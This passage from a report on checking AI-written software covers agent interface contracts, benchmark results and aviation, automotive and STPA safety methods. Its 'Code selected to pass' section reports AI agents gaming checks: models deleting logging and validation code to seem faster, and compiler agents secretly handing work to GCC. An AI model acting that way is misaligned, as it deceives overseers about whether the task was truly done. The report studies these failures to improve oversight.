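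The table shows how often the final program met both requirements. The open-weight figures are averages for three models, each used with two agent programs. The open-weight models ran on a larger set of tasks than Opus 4.8, so comparisons are safer within a column than between columns.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
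|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Second agent continues from the first one's code | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| In parallel, able to send messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| The same, and each also knows the other's task | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

Agents recovered most of the loss when they knew the other agent's task. Agents without that knowledge had no written contract for their shared code, so their results show what happens when nobody specifies an interface. This supports the proposal's emphasis on contracts, although a full description of the other task gives an agent much more information than a contract would.

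Better checks of each part helped but left most of the failures in place. When the researchers let each Opus 4.8 agent debug its half of a contradictory task against the real tests for that half, the pair succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 98% for a single agent that had the tests for both halves.

An overseer would notice many of these failures. When both halves of a contradictory task passed their own tests but no combination worked, Git, the standard tool for combining changes, reported a conflict 98% of the time. The complementary tasks are more worrying. In 53% of their failures, the halves merged without conflict but didn't work together because they used different names, lists of inputs or shapes of data. A compiler would catch some of these mismatches. Mediratta and colleagues also chose pairs of tasks that interact, so their failure rates would be too high for ordinary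 work.

Stronger models have appeared since, but they still often produce programs that work in most parts but not as a whole. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents write computer games, GPT-6 Astra passed 93.2% of one group of checks on average but met every requirement in only 26 of 47 tasks. Interface faults aren't necessarily the reason, since an agent that met each of ten independent requirements 93.2% of the time would meet all ten only 49% of the time.

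### Does the structure decay?

Module-by-module checking depends on the boundaries between modules staying meaningful as the code changes. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) argues that agents make locally correct changes while drifting from the overall design, as happened at Basecamp. *Microskill Architecture* (2026) describes a "Modular Mirage", in which generated code is split into separate files that still depend closely on one another.

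The measurements conflict. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which tested the models available in March, agents repeatedly extended their own programs. Structural erosion, as the benchmark measures it, increased in 77% of the runs, and the agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in 473 human-written projects. Better prompts made the initial code cleaner but didn't stop it from getting worse.

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, found no such decline between modules. They compared 74 established Java projects that had begun using agents with 77 similar projects that had not. Over the next six months, the first group's code grew 12.8% more than expected without agents. But there was no detectable change in the number of architectural smells, which are troublesome patterns such as packages that depend on each other in a circle.

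The difference may be partly because people had already designed these projects and still worked on them, whereas the agents in the benchmark worked alone. It may also depend on where the code gets worse. Larsen and Moghaddam cite a study of 806 projects in which adopting Cursor led to 30% more warnings from automatic code checkers and 41% higher complexity. They suggest, but have not tested, that agents write more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them.

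If so, that would favor interface checking, because the mess would stay inside the modules, where the overseer doesn't have to look. But the study's tool detects only visible dependencies, so hidden ones could have multiplied without changing its results. Six months is also a short time in the life of a program.

### What agents can do that teams rarely did

Human programmers often leave interfaces undocumented because writing contracts is slow and dull. Agents can write a contract for every function, and they give teams a reason to record what everyone on the team already knows. The OpenAI team found that Codex couldn't use decisions that were made in chat threads or never written down, so they moved that knowledge into files alongside the code. Missing information of this kind caused many of the interface faults in the older studies.

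But code doesn't always follow the written rules. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules that developers had written for agents about which parts of a program may use which. At least 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written, usually by older code. One rule banned a library from "business code" that used it in 107 places. In such cases, the agent's instructions contradict the code it reads. An overseer who reads only the rules would learn what structure the developers intended, which may differ from the actual one.

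Once the rules existed, people and agents mostly kept to them. Ghimire and Damian confirmed only 14 new violations in 7,480 changes to code that the rules covered. The rate was 0.29% for changes with visible signs of an agent and 0.16% for the others, but with so few violations the difference could be due to chance. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) also links written rules for agents to a smaller loss of code quality.

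Agents seem to have more trouble when they must follow many rules at once. In a controlled study that Ghimire and Damian cite, agents' test pass rate fell by an average of 27 percentage points when their tasks included more structural constraints. An automatic check can reject code that breaks such a constraint, but the agent still has to write code that both satisfies the constraint and works.

Agents also make it easier to improve a bad structure. Mozilla's developers needed a major redesign to reduce the connections in their browser. OpenAI's background agents instead propose small repairs continually, and people can review most of them in under a minute. Larger changes still take work to check. Cursor's agents spent three weeks moving the company's code to a different user-interface framework, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automatic tests, but Cursor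 said it still needed careful review.

### Two copies, one mistake

When two engineers write the two sides of an interface, a wrong assumption on one side often conflicts with a correct one on the other, and testing both sides together can expose it. Copies of one model may make the same wrong assumption on both sides.

Suppose the copies that write the shop's order and payment services both write code that treats every currency as having hundredths, as euros and dollars do but the Japanese yen doesn't. For an item that costs 500 yen, the order service sends 50,000 hundredths, and the payment service passes 50,000 to a bank that expects whole yen, so the customer pays 100 times too much. The two services are consistent with each other, and their contract and tests will be consistent with them too if the same model wrote them.

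If each author has a 10% chance of making this mistake, the possibilities look like this:

| Authors | Both right | Only one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent engineers | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Two copies that always assume the same thing | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The copies produce fewer faulty pairs in total, but comparing the two sides can't reveal any of them, so a count of interface faults would make the copies look better than they are.

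Real copies fall somewhere between these rows. No study seems to have measured how often copies of a model share a mistake across an interface. Mediratta and colleagues paired copies of one model, and these often chose different names and data shapes, so copies don't always make the same choices. The wording of a prompt can also lead agents to build differently structured systems for the same task, according to research cited in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026). But names and structure allow several reasonable choices, whereas a misconception that is common in the training data, such as the one about currencies, seems more likely to appear in every copy.

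An overseer can reduce the risk by having a different company's model write the contract or the tests, though asking someone who has sold things in Japan would be better.

### Code selected to pass

Suppose one in 1,000 versions of a module meets its contract without doing the job. A programmer who writes one version has a 0.1% chance of producing one like this. An agent that searches through 1,000 independent versions has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and if skipping the job saves time, an agent looking for the fastest version will favour it. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can have a similar effect, because it also rewards any habit that passes them without solving the problem.

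*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) describes an example from October in which some Qwen and DeepSeek models, asked to make software respond faster, removed code that records what a program is doing or checks that its data is valid. The most common failure, found in 48.7% of the 982 attempts that scored zero, was making correct changes that didn't make the system any faster.

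Code can still satisfy its contract after such a check is removed, because the caller is responsible for meeting the precondition. If the shop relied on tests instead of proofs, a buggy caller could pass a negative amount to a version of `Charge` that accepted it, which would add money to a customer's balance.

The agents that wrote Carlini's compiler also took a shortcut. Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start on some processors, and the agents couldn't get their version below the size limit, so the compiler uses GCC for that code. The kernel starts correctly, but the compiler was meant to do all the work itself. Carlini calls this cheating and warns that unless the check is nearly perfect, Claude will solve the wrong problem.

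The overseer can turn the same kind of search against the contract, by having another agent look for wrong code that meets it.

Overseers cannot use fault rates from honest mistakes, whether by people or AI systems, to put an upper limit on the harm a malicious author could do, because such an author could choose faults that the checks are likely to miss.

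## What must still be checked at the level of the whole system?

Makers of aircraft and cars have long had to decide how far evidence about a part counts towards approval of the whole. Aviation regulators certify a complete aircraft or engine, not the software inside it. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) explains why, using Concorde's tyres as an example. In normal operation, the tyres affect the rest of the aircraft through the wheels and the heat they give off after take-off, and engineers can write requirements for both. But a tyre that disintegrates can pierce the fuel tanks in the wings. No normal interface connects tyres to fuel tanks, and the same tyre might be harmless on another aircraft, so nobody can discover this danger by examining the tyre alone.

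Rushby distinguishes verification, which shows that things work correctly, from certification, which must also show that they can't go badly wrong while other things are failing. The contract for `Charge` describes correct operation but doesn't specify what the order service should do when the payment service stops responding.

### Contracts for failure

Rushby considers modular certification infeasible in general, but proposes a narrower version for software functions that share computers on one aircraft. It uses assume-guarantee reasoning, with one guarantee for each module's normal operation and weaker ones for when something has failed. For the shop, they might look like this:

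| Level | Payment service | Order service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | Answers every request within two seconds | Ships paid orders the same day |
| 1 | May answer late, but never repeats a charge | Holds each order until payment is confirmed |
| 2 | Makes no charges | Accepts no orders |

A failure should not get worse as it spreads. If a module's own faults are no worse than level 1, and every module it deals with delivers level 1 or better, it must also deliver level 1 or better. Suppose the payment service slows down, which is a level 1 fault, and the order service resends every request. If the extra requests stop the payment service completely, the level 1 fault has led to a drop to level 2. Rushby calls this a "domino effect".

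The method also needs partitioning, meaning that something outside the modules stops a failed module from overwriting another's memory or taking its processor time. A failed module may violate its interfaces, so its own contract doesn't protect the other modules. Rushby had not yet tried the method on a real aircraft, and warned that it would be impractical for modules that depend on each other in strong or complex ways.

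### Partial credit for parts

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, lets evidence about software carry over from one aircraft to another. Its guidance, *Reusable Software Components* (AC 20-148, 2004), covers parts such as libraries and operating systems. For each objective in aviation's software standard, the developer claims full, partial or no credit, lists the assumptions behind the claim, and states what work remains. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a larger system, must then confirm the assumptions and finish the work.

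An objective gets only partial credit if the integrator has any work left to do on it, even when the developer has specified exactly what to do. The FAA lists checks that a developer typically can't complete alone, including timing, memory use, robustness tests, and tests with the other software and the hardware. All of these depend on things outside the component. The FAA writes its acceptance letter only after approving a product that contains the component, and that acceptance doesn't count as approval in the next project.

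Newer aircraft often run several functions on shared computers, which is called integrated modular avionics. The industry's guidance for it, DO-297, divides acceptance into four stages: the module, the application that runs on it, the assembled system, and the aircraft. According to the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), the agency issues acceptance letters only for modules and applications, and any change to a component invalidates its letter.

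That last rule is much stricter than the proposal for AI-written software. A payment service that an AI system rewrote every week would need a new letter every week, even if its contract stayed the same. The rule has some justification, because a rewrite can change timing and memory use, which contracts often omit, but it looks excessive for a change that provably affects nothing else.

The European regulator, EASA, doesn't accept such letters for software. Its *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) warns that independently verified applications may not behave as intended once they share a platform, and that identical modules may share a design error and fail together. The same kind of joint failure is a risk when copies of one AI model write several modules.

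But EASA allows applicants to verify applications independently if the system is "composable", meaning that adding an application doesn't invalidate what was already verified about the others. The platform has to give each application its share of resources, keep the applications apart even when one has a design error, and stop faults from spreading. This is the best precedent for module-by-module checking, because engineers don't have to retest every application on the full system. The shop wouldn't qualify while its accounting tool reads the payment service's table directly.

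### Assumptions that someone must confirm later

Car makers use parts that suppliers build without knowing which car they will go into. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German industry association ZVEI, explains that the supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and conditions of use, builds the part to fit those assumptions, and records them in a safety manual. The integrator must check that the assumed requirements match the actual car's and that the car meets the conditions of use. If they don't match, the integrator has to add other safety measures or choose another part.

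Suppose the shop buys a payment service made for any online shop. The service's manual assumes that each decision to buy has one order number, but the shop's client software creates a new number when it retries, so the customer can pay twice. Only someone who compares the manual with the client software can find the mistake, and ZVEI warns that buyers easily overlook this kind of work.

Formal contracts can automate part of the comparison. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues give each component "strong" contracts, which must hold in every system that uses it, and "weak" ones, which apply only in some systems. They applied this to software that positions the lifting arms of two construction machines. They say it isn't reasonable in practice to formalize all safety-relevant information, so their contracts include informal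 clauses, which a prover can't check.

### Starting from the losses

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, starts from the whole system because safety depends on how its parts interact. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The devices worked as their designers intended, but when customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the devices and nobody could drive the cars off.

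Leveson argues that analysing parts separately works only if they behave the same alone as together and have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions. Those conditions are stricter than formal proofs require, since the circular assume-guarantee rule can handle feedback for safety properties. But a proof needs a stated property and a model that includes the relevant surroundings, and the rental company had no obvious reason to include ferries in its model.

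Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is a way to find such properties. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps, which would go like this for the shop:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss might be that a customer can't pay the rent because of the shop's mistake. The hazard is that the shop holds money it isn't owed. A quick refund removes the hazard before it causes the loss.
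2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback comes back. The order service commands the payment service to charge, and the reply is its feedback. Support staff can order refunds, and their feedback is customers' complaints.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that could lead to a hazard.
4. Find the loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

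An article by Google engineers, published by USENIX, lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to the command to charge, they are:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a necessary command | An order ships without payment |
| The command is wrong | The order service charges for an order that the customer has already paid for |
| The timing or sequence is wrong | The charge comes before anyone has checked the stock |
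| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | A monthly charge continues after the customer cancels |

For the second row, the analyst looks for causes in four places. The order service may have a bug. The first charge may have succeeded but the reply got lost, leaving the order service without feedback. The order service may have cancelled the first charge, but the cancellation never arrived. Or the payment service may have carried out one request twice. The two scenarios with lost messages can happen without a bug in either service, so the analysis leads to new requirements that the shop's designers can add to the contracts. For example, the payment service could be required to recognise a repeated request.

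A 2021 outage described by Google's engineers shows why feedback deserves this attention. A program that reduced services' unused computing quotas received a figure for one service's usage that was far too low. It worked as designed and calculated a quota smaller than the service needed. The system waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could intervene, but it sent no warning.

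### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They also report that in some cases, analysts who hadn't been told about an accident found its cause only with STPA. These are strong claims from people who developed and teach the method, and the handbook cites workshop presentations for them but gives no figures. Finding more scenarios also isn't necessarily better, because some may be impossible or trivial.

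The Google engineers report that they found hundreds of scenarios and that each analysis took engineer-weeks of work. The method therefore looks practical for large software, but they don't say how many of the scenarios would have caused outages, or how many another method would have found.

STPA also differs less from component-based methods than Leveson and Thomas suggest. In ZVEI's method for car software, analysts consider how each component's output could be wrong, such as too late, too high or stuck. In ZVEI's steering-lock example, they find that a false speed reading of zero could lock the steering of a moving car. STPA would classify the same danger as incorrect feedback. Component-based methods have more trouble with cases like the ferry, where every component's output meets its specification.

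### Trying the assembled system

Hazard analysis depends on people's model of the system, so an overseer also needs evidence from the system itself.

Integration tests run the real modules together and can expose incompatible data, settings and timing. The best evidence for them comes from past interaction failures collected by Tang and colleagues. Tests that triggered these failures would have exposed most of them, but this doesn't show how often integration tests catch such failures in practice. Tests also run under conditions that somebody chose, which rarely include the heavy load that sets off a wave of retries.

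Fault injection means deliberately causing failures to see how the rest of the system responds. Testers might delay the payment service's reply by three seconds, deliver a message twice, or stop the database in the middle of a charge. This is the most direct test of the weaker guarantees in the table of levels, which matter only when something fails. Natella and colleagues' experiments show that injected faults can spread across an interface, but they don't measure what share of a system's real weaknesses fault injection would find.

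Checks can also continue after release. ZVEI recommends watchdogs, which are timers that detect a late or stuck program, checksums that detect altered messages, and plausibility checks, such as comparing a car's speed with its speed a fiftieth of a second earlier. Plausibility checks miss small errors. A check of the whole shop could instead look for the hazard directly:

```
for any two charges to the same customer:
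  if they are for the same goods, under ten minutes apart,
  and neither has been refunded:
      hold the second order and ask the customer
```

This catches the client that creates a new order number, which a search for two charges with the same order number would miss. It also delays a few customers who meant to place two orders. The check is useful only if the action it triggers is safe, as Ariane 5's software and Cloudflare's showed.

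The last safeguard is gradual release, in which a new version first serves a small share of customers and engineers return to the old version if something goes wrong. It can catch faults that nobody predicted, if they occur often enough. Suppose a fault affects one order in 10,000 and the shop receives 100,000 orders a day. If 1% of orders go to the new version, the fault has about a 10% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance of appearing within a month.

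Even then, somebody or something has to notice the failure. Klein (2025), a Google engineer, treats a release as a control loop in which the command is to restore the previous version and the feedback includes errors and customers' complaints. The weeks of delay before Google's quota outage gave no protection because that feedback was missing. Restoring the old version also can't undo a leak of card numbers, and it may not end an overload that sustains itself. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare have adopted staged releases, but that doesn't show how many faults the practice catches.

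### Who does the work

AI systems can already write and run tests, so they can do much of this work without people. The division below is a judgement about which tasks depend on what the owners want or on facts outside the software.

| Check | AI systems can | People still have to |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming assumptions | Compare formal assumptions with contracts | Confirm facts about customers, equipment and the law |
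| STPA | Draft the control structure and list scenarios | Choose the losses and decide which risks are acceptable |
| Integration tests and fault injection | Write the tests, run them and investigate failures | Decide what the system should do when a part fails |
| Checks after release | Write the checks and watch for violations | Choose between stopping and continuing with reduced service |
| Gradual release | Compare versions and restore the old one | Set the limits and deal with harm already done |

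Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes STPA as a human-driven process that prompts questions about a system's goals. An AI system could ask the same questions and suggest answers, but it would be guessing which losses the owners consider unacceptable. Listing unsafe commands is more mechanical, and Thomas worked on automating the method in the thesis *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*.

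The work these checks require grows at different rates as a system gets larger. Suppose a system has 200 modules, each connected to five others, for a total of 500 connections. Testing three kinds of fault on each connection takes 1,500 tests, but testing every pair of those faults takes about 1.1 million. Without partitioning, any of the 19,900 pairs of modules may interfere through shared memory or processor time, even if they have no declared connection.

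The work required by STPA grows more slowly. If each connection carries one command, and each command can be unsafe in four ways with four possible causes each, there are 8,000 scenarios to consider. An AI system could draft them all quickly, but a person who spent five minutes on each would need about 17 working weeks. Analysts can reduce the number by treating a group of modules, such as the payment service and its database, as a single module and examining the details only where a hazard seems possible, but they may then miss a problem inside a group.

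Gradual release takes about as much work for a large system as for a small one, but the work grows with the number of changes. If AI systems make ten changes a day and each must be tried on 1% of orders for a month, about 300 changes are on trial at once. Releasing changes in batches reduces the number of separate trials, but when a batch fails, someone has to find out which change or combination of changes caused the failure.
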